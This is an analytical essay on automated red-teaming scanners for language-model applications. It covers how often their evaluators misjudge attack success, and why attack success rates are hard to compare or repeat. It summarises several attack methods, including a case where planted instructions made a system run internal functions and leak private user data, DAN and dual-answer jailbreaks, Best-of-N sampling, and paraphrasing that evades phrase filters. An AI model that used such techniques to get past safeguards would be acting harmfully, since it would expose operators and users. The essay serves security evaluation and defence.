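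In *When 'AI red teaming' becomes security theater*, Matteo Dora, the chief technology officer of Giskard, describes teams that run a set of attack prompts, collect the outputs, produce a nice report and call it red teaming. He admits that some of Giskard's own tools made this easy. He still thinks everybody should run such a scan as a first step, but he objects to stopping there, without the slow work of understanding a particular system and imagining failures that aren't on any checklist. His admission carries some weight because it reflects badly on his own product. But according to *Matteo Dora*, AI Week's conference speaker profile, his team carries out security assessments for organisations, so he also has something to offer customers who find a scan too shallow.

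A scan can mislead when a packaged set of prompts is used in place of a threat model, a danger that CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design* also raises. Of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nobody would accept, such as leaks of private information. A scanner that takes its prompts from this literature may give the travel company many tests for offensive language but few for leaked bookings. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) sees a similar danger in outdated benchmarks and proposes a better automated attacker. That would still fall short of red teaming as defined in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), which is critical thinking about a whole design, including its basic assumptions and governance. Even up-to-date attack prompts will not lead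 the travel company to ask whether its chatbot needs the power to issue refunds.

A low score can also have causes unrelated to security. Walton lists expiring logins and wrongly formatted messages among the routine problems of testing, and warns that a tester may not be testing the layer she thinks she is. If the travel company's login expired after the tenth prompt, the other 190 might return only error pages, and a rule-based evaluator looking for signs of a jailbreak would mark every one as a failed attack. Schulhoff describes a similar problem with guardrails, which companies usually test with fixed prompts written to attack other models. This makes the guardrails look stronger than they are.

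Others want scanners for the reports they produce. Forrester advises security leaders to use red teaming to prove their value, because customers want safety reports and regulators demand governance. A shallow scan may well satisfy a customer who doesn't know what to ask, and the company then has little reason to pay for a deeper test.

### Scanners can find faults but cannot certify security

Microsoft's red team relies heavily on automation, but one of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. In one operation, the team used prompts in a language with little training data to identify a system's internal Python functions. It then planted instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions,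 and used the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote these prompts by hand. A scanner could have helped with the first step by trying many languages, but someone still had to recognize that the function names were worth pursuing.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative information about which attacks work and what they expose. Practitioners increasingly use it to produce success rates, and then draw conclusions about safety that the rates often cannot support. Part of the reason is an asymmetry between showing that a fault exists and showing that none does. The argument runs as follows:

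1. A system has a fault if at least one input causes a harmful result. It has no faults only if every input an attacker could send is harmless.
2. One confirmed success therefore proves a fault. "Confirmed" means that a competent person has read the response, agrees that it breaks the operator's policy and knows that it came from the system customers will use.
3. A scan tries a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and a clean result leaves the rest untested.
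4. Attackers don't choose inputs the way a scanner does. They pick ones that suit the target, learn from its refusals and keep going.
5. An attacker may need only one success, whereas the ASR is an average over all attempts.

It follows that a low ASR is evidence about attacks like those in the scan, and much weaker evidence about any others.

A clean scan is weak evidence of safety even against an attacker who uses the scanner's own methods. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others. A scan of 200 attempts would come back clean about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰), but an attacker who made 500 attempts would succeed at least once more than 99% of the time. After a clean scan of 200 attempts, the usual 95% upper limit on the success rate is still about 1.5%.

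More prompts would lower that limit but would not fix deeper problems, such as an evaluator that misapplies the definition of success or a list of goals that leaves out refunds. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an ASR as an estimate of a probability that depends on three choices: what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how often they pursue each one, and what resources and information they can use. A larger scan gives a more precise estimate for one set of choices.

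The asymmetry is a matter of degree, however, and defenders of scanning can fairly say that a clean result is some evidence that a fault is absent. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the scanner is to find the fault if it exists. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her chatbot leaks bookings, and that her scanner never raises a false alarm. If it catches such leaks 90% of the time, a clean scan should reduce her estimate to about 9%. If it catches them 20% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 44%. She can work this out only if someone has measured the scanner's recall for that kind of fault.

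Another objection, from Schulhoff, is that every current language model is vulnerable, so an automated attacker will always find thousands of prompts that work, and finding them has no value for most companies. If he is right, a clean scan mainly shows that the scanner was weak. The Microsoft team cites related theoretical work, according to which a long enough prompt can draw out any response that a model has some chance of giving.

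This is a good argument against paying to learn that a model can be jailbroken. It is a much weaker argument against paying to learn that a customer can make a particular chatbot send money, because the company can fix that with a permission check even if the model remains just as easy to trick. Schulhoff recommends testing the connection between models and other software. He also sells human red teaming and courses, so he has a financial interest in automated tools failing, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

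### Five questions that divide the views

Much of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can measure. The table sets out what they should find if each view is right.

| Question | If scanners raise the minimum | If scanners create false assurance | If scanners are good only for discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do evaluators judge attacks correctly? | Mostly, for common attacks, so teams without specialists can act on the results | Often not, and the successes they miss make systems look safer | Often not, but people can check the responses marked as successes |
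| Can teams compare and repeat scores? | Yes, with the same tool and settings, so a returning fault is visible | No, but companies and customers compare them anyway | Rarely, though people can often reproduce a particular fault |
| Do different tools find the same real faults? | They agree on well-known faults, so any good tool is a sound start | They disagree, so the verdict depends on which tool a company picks | They find different real faults, so it pays to run several |
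| Does a clean scan predict resistance to attackers? | Yes, for casual attackers who copy known methods | No, and adaptive attackers regularly break systems with clean scans | Only for attacks close to those in the scan |
| Do users fix what the scanners find? | Yes, and later scans confirm that the fixes last | Seldom; they file the report or block only the tested wording | Yes, where someone investigates the cause; less so where a team only tracks the score |

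Evaluator errors matter in different ways under each of the three views. A team that scans only for discovery can read the flagged responses and discard the false positives. It will find successful attacks that the evaluator missed only if it also reads some of the responses marked as failed attacks, and few teams will read many of those in a scan of several thousand prompts.

Those who think scanners raise the minimum level of security and those who think they only help find faults disagree most directly about the release check that 8kSec recommends. Passing a build because the scan found nothing new is much like giving it a limited security certification. The check is easier to defend if the team takes a pass to mean only that certain known faults have not come back. Even then, the team has to run each prompt several times, because a single attempt will usually miss a fault that appears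 in one response out of ten.

The most direct evidence on whether scanners are security theatre is whether users fix the problems the scanners find. A scanner is theatre if its reports make managers more confident and nobody repairs anything, even if its evaluators are perfect. A mediocre scanner that leads a company to make its system harder to attack is not theatre there, although the company's managers may still trust the system more than they should.

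## How often scanners misjudge whether an attack succeeded

In the second half of 2024, Brokman and colleagues ran what they believe is the first hands-on comparison of open-source scanners. They tested garak, PyRIT, Giskard and CyberSecEval against four models (Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small), using about 5,000 attack prompts. They labelled 1,045 responses by hand to check the scanners' evaluators and found notable errors in every tool. In the worst case, garak's evaluators had an error rate of 37% in detecting successful attacks.

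The 37% figure comes from a narrow sample. It applies to garak's "context and continuation" attacks on Command R, a group of 2,852 prompts, but the hand-labelled sample came from 90 prompts in two probe families. One family, Misleading, later turned out to have by far the least accurate evaluator that researchers have measured in garak, so 37% may well overstate the errors in the whole group. For garak's jailbreak and malicious-code prompts, the margin of error was between 10.7% and 18.3%, depending on the target. However, Brokman and colleagues left out responses with ambiguous outcomes, which an engineer running a real scan also has to deal with.

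One comparison of scanners ranks PyRIT's evaluators as the most reliable, but the ranking is hard to confirm. Some of the error rates it lists for PyRIT look like fractions printed as percentages, so 0.1% may mean 10%. It also includes only 45 labelled multi-turn conversations from PyRIT, so a single mistake would produce an error rate of 2.2%.

An evaluator can miss a successful attack. In one example, the model replied to a DAN jailbreak that it was "able and willing to make unethical content", but Giskard's rule-based evaluator treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal and recorded the attack as failed.

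The other mistake came from an LLM evaluator in PyRIT. The attack prompt called for two answers to a question about hiding one's tracks online, one marked "classic" and one marked "jailbreak". The target refused in the classic answer and gave the advice in the jailbreak answer. The evaluator wrote that the reply contained the information, but recorded the attack as a failure because the reply also contained a refusal.

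PyRIT's evaluators can also err in the other direction. According to *Refusal Scorer*, a page in Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, evaluators that rate harm on a scale tend to give high scores to refusals such as "Sorry I can't help you build a bomb" because the response mentions a bomb. Microsoft suggests combining several evaluators so that each judges only one thing.

### CyberSecEval's evaluators

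CyberSecEval's code tests had a margin of error between 18% and 20% for all four models, about twice what Meta's own figures imply. If the Insecure Code Detector flags 30% of responses, with the 96% precision and 79% recall Meta gives, it should mislabel about 9% of all responses, wrongly flagging about 1% and missing about 8%.

The two figures are not strictly comparable. The 140 responses that Brokman and colleagues labelled for these tests include answers to requests for help with cyberattacks, and *LLMSecCode* (2024) notes that CyberSecEval uses a second language model to judge those answers. In one case, the target wrote code for a network that keeps attackers' servers hidden, and the evaluator classified it as harmless. CyberSecEval gave no explanation for the classification.

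The results do fit Hariharan and colleagues' criticism of the suite's insecure-code detection. Some of the detector's rules are simple text searches. One flags any call to `strcpy`, even if the program has already checked that the text fits. Meta's high precision figure suggests that such false alarms are rare and that the larger problem is insecure code that no rule covers.

### Two evaluators, the same responses

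Erez and colleagues, who also work at Fujitsu, examined garak more closely in March 2026. They scanned Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with 25 attack categories from garak 0.13.2, in which 82% of the built-in evaluators were rule-based. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category, and collected about 23,000 responses in total. Because they set the temperature, which controls random variation in the output, to zero, the repeated scans probably produced much the same text, and the number of distinct responses may be closer to 7,500.

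They labelled every response twice, once with garak's default evaluator and once with Grok-4.1, a language model from xAI that they gave general criteria for a successful attack. For each category, they calculated how often the two labels differed:

D = (1/N) × Σ 1{E₁(xᵢ, yᵢ) ≠ E₂(xᵢ, yᵢ)}

E₁ and E₂ are the two evaluators, and the other letters mean the same as in the ASR formula. The expression after the sum sign equals 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match, so D is the share of responses on which the evaluators disagree.

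D can reveal disagreements that comparing scores would miss. In the travel company's invented scan, the rule-based evaluator gave an ASR of 23% and the LLM evaluator gave 12%, a gap of 11 percentage points. But given the successes and errors of each, they must have disagreed on at least 15% of the responses. The gap is smaller because some disagreements cancel out when the scanner adds up the labels.

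Erez and colleagues considered a category unstable if D was above 5%, and 22 of the 25 categories were. In six, the evaluators disagreed on more than half of the responses. Two evaluators that each tossed a coin would disagree about half of the time, so a much higher rate suggests a systematic cause. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which changing the evaluator reversed which of two Claude models looked weaker.

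Because D doesn't show which evaluator is wrong, Erez and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.2, label the responses in the 22 unstable categories without seeing the earlier labels. They instructed it to identify the goal of the attack, check whether the response met that goal, and only then decide. Measured against GPT-5.2's labels, garak's default evaluators were 72% accurate and Grok-4.1 was 89% accurate.

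The improvement also appeared with other models. GPT-4o was right 85% of the time, and Phi-4, a much smaller open model from Microsoft, was right 82% of the time. A majority vote of these two and Grok-4.1 was right 88% of the time, slightly less often than Grok-4.1 alone, because the two weaker models could outvote it.

### Where the default evaluators fail

The averages hide very large differences between categories, as this selection from the accuracy figures of Erez and colleagues shows:

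| Attack category | What the attacker wants | garak's default evaluator | Grok-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | The target goes along with a false claim | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| MalwareGen | The target writes malicious code | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Topic | The target discusses a controversial subject | 51.2% | 59.5% |
| Leak Replay | The target reproduces text from its training data | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| AV Spam Scanning | The target prints a string that security software blocks | 100.0% | 97.8% |

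In the Misleading category, the two evaluators disagreed on 97% of the responses. Reversing all of the default evaluator's labels would have made them 98% accurate. The likely cause is that garak counts an attack as successful if a small language model finds that the response doesn't contradict the misleading claim. A target that declined to write the requested text but didn't dispute the claim could therefore appear to have endorsed it.

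A similar problem affects one of garak's general-purpose evaluators, which searches for refusal phrases and marks the attack as successful if it finds none. The phrases come from ChatGPT messages in conversations that researchers used to train Vicuna, a 2023 model. A newer model may refuse in different words, and the evaluator would then count the refusal as a successful attack.

Two of garak's own evaluators can disagree widely about the same responses. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a garak scan of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with one version of the DAN jailbreak. The evaluator that looks for signs of the DAN character found no successes in 127 responses, while the one that looks for missing refusals found 60. The attack success rate was therefore 0% by the first evaluator and 47% by the second. Neither figure is necessarily right. If a response neither announces the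 character nor contains a familiar refusal, a person has to read it to judge whether the attack succeeded.

In the Topic category, neither evaluator did much better than chance. Erez and colleagues suggest that when both have low accuracy, the definition of success may be ambiguous, and developers should then rewrite or remove the attack. Improving the evaluator cannot settle whether a polite, noncommittal reply counts as discussing a forbidden subject.

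Rules do best when success means that a particular string appears in the response. A rule can check exactly whether the target printed the string that security software blocks, so a language model can only introduce mistakes. garak's default evaluators beat Grok-4.1 in four of the 22 categories, including the two in the table's last rows. In another of the four, which tests for control codes that can tamper with a user's terminal, they led by only 0.3 points.

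### The cost of better evaluators

Erez and colleagues spent $14 to $15 generating the responses for one full scan. They then calculated the effect of replacing garak's default evaluators with Grok-4.1 one at a time, starting with the category where the switch improved accuracy the most.

Replacing the first few evaluators raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for an extra $0.15, or about 1.5 cents per percentage point. Further replacements raised accuracy to 88.6% and the extra cost to $1.66, or about 23 cents for each additional point. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% after 17 replacements. Replacing every evaluator cost $5.25 and gave 89.3% accuracy.

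Selective replacement works better partly because the default evaluators are more accurate in a few categories, so replacing them there adds errors. Cost also varies widely by category. Latent Injection, a category of attacks that hide instructions inside longer texts, accounted for 47% of the text that Grok-4.1 read, which would be about $2.50 of the $5.25. Using Grok-4.1 in that category raised accuracy only from 89.3% to 91.3%.

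The 0.6-point advantage over full replacement is small, though, and probably slightly overstated. Erez and colleagues chose the order of replacement using the same responses on which they measured the result, so some of the advantage may be luck. A team also has to know which evaluators to replace. Erez and colleagues determined this by having GPT-5.2 label the responses, and the $1.66 covers only Grok-4.1, not the labeling. Another team could reuse their ranking, but it may not hold for that team's target.

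For the travel company, which runs one scan before release, $5.25 is trivial compared with the cost of an hour of an engineer's time. The company could use an LLM evaluator for every category except the few that test for exact strings. The cost curve matters more to a team that runs a full scan on every code change.

### How far to trust the 72% and the 89%

Both figures measure agreement with GPT-5.2, which also makes mistakes. The paper's first author labelled 200 responses by hand, and GPT-5.2 matched 93% of those labels. If GPT-5.2 is wrong 7% of the time, each accuracy figure could be off by up to seven points, which puts Grok-4.1 between 82% and 96% and the default evaluators between 65% and 79%. These ranges don't overlap, so Grok-4.1 was very probably more accurate overall.

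The hand-labelled sample provides much weaker evidence about individual categories, because its 200 responses are spread over 25 categories, an average of only eight each. GPT-5.2's 14 mistakes were also concentrated in a few categories, including Topic and Encoding. In Encoding attacks, the attacker disguises a request in a code, and the target may decode only part of it.

Some of the default evaluators' errors may come from defining success differently. GPT-5.2, Grok-4.1 and the human annotator all judged whether the response achieved the goal of the attack. The DAN evaluator in garak only checks whether the target has adopted the character, so it can be correct about that and still disagree with a judgment of whether the response was harmful. Most engineers want to know about the harm, so the comparison is still useful to them, but it doesn't show that the evaluators failed at what their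 developers wrote them to do.

Accuracy can also mislead when few attacks succeed, since Microsoft's PyRIT documentation warns against relying on it when one label is much more common than the other. In the travel company's scan, the rule-based evaluator was right about 162 of the 200 responses, or 81%. An evaluator that marked every attack as a failure would have been right 90% of the time but missed every successful attack. The averages of 72% and 89% don't show how many errors were false alarms, which waste an engineer's time, and how many were missed attacks, which make a system look safer than it is.

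Erez and colleagues report that an attack success rate can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction depending on the evaluator. They add and subtract the evaluator's whole error rate, which gives an outer limit because it assumes that every mistake goes the same way.

The two Fujitsu studies share two authors, and Erez and colleagues propose their own remedy for the problem they measure. Both facts are reasons to look for evidence from other researchers, though neither makes the results wrong.

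### Independent tests of LLM evaluators

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four evaluators on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Three people labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One evaluator was a classifier that HarmBench's developers trained to judge such responses. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short written instruction.

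| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 90% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 77% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 17% | 62% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 89% | 6% | 57% | 3% |

The last column is calculated from Gao's other figures. Human labelers judged about 45% of the responses harmful, but the same responses could have produced an attack success rate from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge model. The small general-purpose models were usually right when they flagged a response, but the two Qwen models missed most of the harmful ones, so a team using either would probably see a misleadingly low attack success rate.

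These models are far weaker than Grok-4.1, and Gao did not tune the instructions, which may explain some of the misses. But the study also confirms that the mistake Brokman and colleagues found in PyRIT is common. When Gao put a one-sentence refusal before harmful text, the three general-purpose models reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct labels, while the trained classifier reversed 0.4%.

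The most pessimistic results come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026). The researchers attacked four open models using five methods and collected 6,642 human labels. They tested four specialised evaluators, including the HarmBench classifier, on a set of responses of which half were harmful. Their accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. On replies from Llama 3.1 8B to plain harmful requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time.

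The same classifier was 90% accurate in Gao's test. Much of the difference probably comes from how Schwinn and colleagues selected their responses. To save labelling effort, they kept only responses that another evaluator, based on a benchmark called StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. This removed nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to label and make up most of the responses in an ordinary scan. The coin flip in the title therefore describes how evaluators perform on hard cases, not on a whole scan.

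However, the cases left on an engineer's list of successful attacks are hard to judge. Human readers judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses (22%) to be harmful. If her list is similar, a second automatic evaluator cannot sort it reliably, and she will have to read it herself.

Schwinn and colleagues also found that attacks which make many attempts accumulate false successes. One of their five methods, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would mark about ten of 10,000 refusals as successes, and a scanner that counts a goal as achieved after any success would report a successful attack when every attempt had failed. They recommend collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

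Agreement between evaluators was a poor sign that a label was correct. For some kinds of request, the four evaluators agreed almost unanimously on the wrong label. When three of them mislabelled a response, the fourth usually did too. The close agreement between Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 therefore calls for caution, because two language models may make the same mistakes. In the study by Erez and colleagues, the main protection against such shared errors is the set of 200 hand-labelled responses.

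Neither independent study tested garak's own evaluators or a leading commercial model, so the evidence that a strong model makes a good evaluator for a scanner still comes mostly from Fujitsu. The independent studies support only the narrower conclusion that the choice of model matters a great deal and that good results on one set of responses may not carry over to another.

### Changes since the tests

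Scanner developers have started to measure their evaluators. By December 2026, garak had reached version 0.18.0, five minor versions after the one that Erez and colleagues tested. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the developers now compare evaluators with responses that people and language models have labelled. They rank each one by its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

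F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

garak calls a score above 0.8 excellent. The travel company's LLM evaluator, with a precision of 75% and a recall of 90%, would score 0.82, even though one in four of the attacks it flags did not succeed. The developers have not yet measured every evaluator, and they caution that F1 may mean little for those that search for a fixed marker.

Garak has also offered LLM evaluators since 2024, according to release notes copied by the package-security service Safety CLI. One checks for refusals, while another checks whether the response contains harmful content that serves the attacker's goal, so a reply that begins with "Sure" but offers nothing harmful counts as safe. By default, garak uses Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model, for this. Users can choose a stronger model, and results from Gao and from Erez and colleagues suggest that they should. Garak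 also still includes the older search for refusal phrases.

PyRIT has made a similar change. Microsoft (2026) describes a system that tests PyRIT's evaluators against human labels and stores the results under an identifier built from each evaluator's configuration. Rewriting an evaluator's instructions changes the identifier, so engineers can see that the old accuracy figures no longer apply. CSET found no discussion of evaluator reliability in the documentation of the tools it surveyed, so the situation has improved for at least these two projects.

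The measurements also affect garak's reports. Its confidence intervals for the ASR allow for evaluator errors where the developers have measured them. Otherwise, as garak's *Reporting* explains, the calculation assumes a perfect evaluator. For the travel company's rule-based evaluator, which marked 46 of 200 attacks as successful, such an interval would run from about 17% to 29%. The true rate in that example was 10%. If the engineer knew the evaluator's recall and false positive rate, she could work back to it:

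true rate = (reported ASR − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate) = (0.23 − 0.178) / (0.70 − 0.178) ≈ 0.10

She would need those two numbers for her own chatbot's responses. Figures from another model may not apply, because Schwinn and colleagues found that the same evaluator's accuracy varied between target models.

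## Whether scan scores can be compared and repeated

After correcting a score for the evaluator's mistakes, an engineer will usually want to compare it with another score. The travel company may be choosing between two models for its chatbot, or checking whether last week's repair worked. Chouldechova and colleagues say that for such comparisons, both scores must estimate the same thing and each must measure it validly. This means that the prompts and the evaluator must capture what the tester meant by a successful attack.

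They illustrate the first condition with a drug trial. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the new drug would have an unfair advantage, because fewer patients die in two years than in three. Enrolling more patients would not remove that advantage.

### How the counting rule changes the score

Suppose one attempt at an attack succeeds with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, K of them all fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one success is therefore:

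1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten, 40% for 50 and 98% for 392. A scanner that makes 392 attempts per goal and counts the goal as achieved after any success could therefore report an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% for a target that resists 99% of attempts.

In a published comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, the developers of one jailbreak method reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for a rival. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the developers had collected 392 responses to each request with their own method, eight under each of 49 sampling settings, and taken the best, but had collected only one response per request with the rival. The new method may well be better, but these two scores aren't enough to establish that.

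Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with 49 responses per request under every setting. About 20% of single responses succeeded under nearly all of the settings, but the best-of-49 score rose with the temperature. At a higher temperature, some requests that the target had almost always refused gained a small chance of success, which adds up over 49 attempts. Other requests became less likely to succeed, so the average hardly changed.

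For the same reason, nobody can convert one kind of score into the other from the average alone, just as the travel company's 20 real successes could amount to 10% or 50% of its goals. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* gives a formula for estimating the success rate per attempt, p, from a best-of-K score, p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)^(1/K), with the warning that it assumes identical, independent attempts. If one request in ten always succeeded and the others never did, the best-of-ten score would be 10% and the formula would put p at about 1%, when the real rate is 10%.

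Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent 160 unaltered requests from an earlier study to Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model. With 50 responses per request at a very high temperature, the ASR reached 0.83. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others scored less than 0.6. The two studies used different evaluators, so their scores are not strictly comparable either. Fifty attempts also give an evaluator 50 chances to make a false positive. Even so, a scanner that reports a best-of-50 score for an elaborate attack should also report one for the plain request, so that readers can tell how much the elaboration added.

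Working scanners differ in their counting rules too. garak's *Reading the results* describes a run in which 17 of 20 responses were acceptable, for a failure rate of 15%. Palo Alto Networks' commercial scanner also sends each prompt several times, but it counts an attack only once, no matter how many times it succeeds. If all 20 responses came from the same prompt, this scanner would record one successful attack out of one, or 100%.

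A scan's score also depends on how the tool counts attacks that crash. In an example from Strands Agents' *Reading the report*, three of six attacks succeeded, two failed and one crashed. The tool leaves out the crashed attack and reports 60%, whereas a tool that counted the crash as a failed attack would report 50%.

### Evaluators that err differently on each system

Two scores with the same counting rule can still mislead if the evaluator makes different mistakes on the two systems. The formula that linked the travel company's reported ASR to its true rate shows why. With a for the true rate, TPR (true positive rate) for recall and FPR for the false positive rate, it reads:

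expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two equally vulnerable systems, with a = 0.5. The evaluator has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16 on system A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on system B.

System A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

System B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The evaluator is 80% accurate on both systems, so a tester who checked only its accuracy would see no problem and would probably choose system A, which looks 14 percentage points safer. If A's true rate were 60% instead of 50%, it would score 52% and still look safer than B.

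Real evaluators make more mistakes on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers who found that both their rule-based evaluator and one based on GPT-4 often marked a distinctive kind of harmless response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made such mistakes with other models. Another group found that the ASR fell as the target's responses got longer. Extra text at the end should seldom make a harmful response harmless, so the evaluator was plausibly making different mistakes on long responses. A company that compares two models therefore needs to know the evaluator's recall and false positive rate on each.

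### Test prompts that break no policy

A score also loses its meaning if the target can comply with a prompt without doing anything wrong. The 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues re-sent came from a study that sorted them into 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. One of these supposedly harmful requests asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of the requests "succeeded" on the first attempt with no attack.

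The researchers compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying with one request would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as write campaign emails. The original study had reported an attack success rate above 0.80 for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as a sign that jailbreaks worked despite OpenAI's ban. Other readers might classify a few of the borderline requests differently, but hardly enough to support that conclusion. The 0.83 score from plain repetition came from the same requests, so part of it may also reflect harmless answers.

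Promptfoo recommends running the prompts first without any attack. A high success rate at that stage may mean that the prompts are harmless, the criteria are wrong, or the target complies with harmful requests, so somebody has to read a sample to tell which.

Comparing categories within one scan is also unreliable. If the travel chatbot scores 40% for offensive language and 10% for data leakage, the leakage prompts may have been harder. In garak's *FAQ*, its developers answer "No" when asked whether the results have scientific validity, and they tell users not to compare scores from different probes.

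### Why a repeated scan gives a different score

Suppose the engineer avoids all these problems by scanning the same chatbot twice with the same tool. The score may still change.

Part of the variation comes from the target's randomness. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices). An LLM evaluator labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

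Setting the temperature to zero reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. Between 5% and 12% of the requests still changed label from one seed to another, compared with 13% to 24% at a temperature of 1.0. The changes at zero are probably due to tiny rounding differences in the hardware and some inconsistency in the evaluator. The overall score should vary much less than the individual labels, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. The requests whose labels changed most often tended to be ones where it is debatable whether complying does harm, especially requests for copyrighted text.

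An LLM evaluator can also label the same response differently from one run to the next. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give the example of ten responses, seven clearly harmful and three borderline. If the evaluator flags each borderline response half the time, the ASR can be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

In one set of experiments, the evaluator's repeated judgments always agreed when its temperature was zero. At a temperature of 1.0, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the evaluator judged the response harmful ten times in a row, and one method's attack success rate fell from 86% to 32%. Some tests used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict could move a score by ten points. Requiring ten out of ten is also strict. An evaluator that recognises a harmful response 90% of the time would do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Setting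 the evaluator's temperature to zero is a simpler way to make its verdicts more consistent, but it doesn't make them more accurate.

The target may also have changed between the scans. A supplier can update a model or its filters without changing the model's name, so the travel company should request a dated version if the supplier offers one. Developers may also have trained the new version on the test prompts, in which case, Chouldechova and colleagues point out, the same procedure no longer measures the same thing.

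If an attacker model writes the prompts during the scan, each scan is a different test. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, had a language model paraphrase a set of attack prompts without changing their purpose. The block rate of a filter that looked for known phrases fell by 15 percentage points for jailbreaks and 25 points for attempts to extract a system prompt. The engineer can avoid this variation by saving the prompts from the first scan and sending them again. She can't fully do this with a multi-turn attack, because the later messages depend on the target's replies.

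Updating the scanner can change the score as well. garak condenses a whole run into one score from 1.0 to 5.0, and its *Tier-Based Score Aggregation* warns that no garak score is stable over time. The developers intend this and expect newer versions to give the same target worse scores. A change in the mix of attacks could easily make a score worse. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), presented at a machine learning conference, reproduced 30 attacks under fixed conditions and reports that the attack success rate for a single model could range from 0% to 94% depending on the attack.

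garak also reports a relative score, which compares the target with a reference group of recent models. garak's *Calibration* acknowledges that updating the group often would make runs hard to compare. The travel chatbot could drop from above average to below average without giving a single different response, just because the developers had replaced some older models in the group with stronger ones.

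An agent's scan score can also depend on its harness, the software that gives the model its tools and memory and carries out its steps. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports research by the security company Lasso, which found that the harness can influence red-teaming performance as much as the model does. A score for one agent may therefore be a poor guide to another that runs the same model in a different harness.

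### How much scanners vary in practice

Few people have published measurements of how much LLM security scanners' scores vary between runs, and there appears to be no published figure for identical garak, PyRIT, Promptfoo or Giskard scans of a live application. Erez and colleagues ran each garak scan three times but report averages over the runs.

Maiorano scanned each of four simulated chatbots ten times, and each chatbot's number of findings in each category was the same in all ten scans. The chatbots were small programs with fixed responses, so the result shows that a scanner with prepared prompts and rule-based checks doesn't necessarily introduce variation itself. Maiorano expects the counts to vary when a real language model is answering.

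Praxen is an open-source scanner that uses a language model to review an agent's code. According to its *Understanding Run-to-Run Variability*, the number of findings at a given severity typically changes by two or three between runs. The overall score, built from ratings of 0 to 5, usually stays within 0.3 of its centre but can move by 0.5. Praxen's developers offer these figures as guidance and don't describe the runs they are based on. They also say that a real finding "shows up every time", which is hard to reconcile with evidence from similar tools.

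*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested language models that search ordinary code for security faults, repeating identical scans five times. Among the models' reports, 85% of those that matched Snyk's own code scanner appeared in all five runs, compared with 14% of the rest. Snyk sells the scanner, which served as the reference, and some of the unmatched reports may have been real faults that it missed.

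In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an LLM agent examined the same version of Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times. It reported 243 different findings, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one. A second run added 32 new findings on average, and a third added 18.

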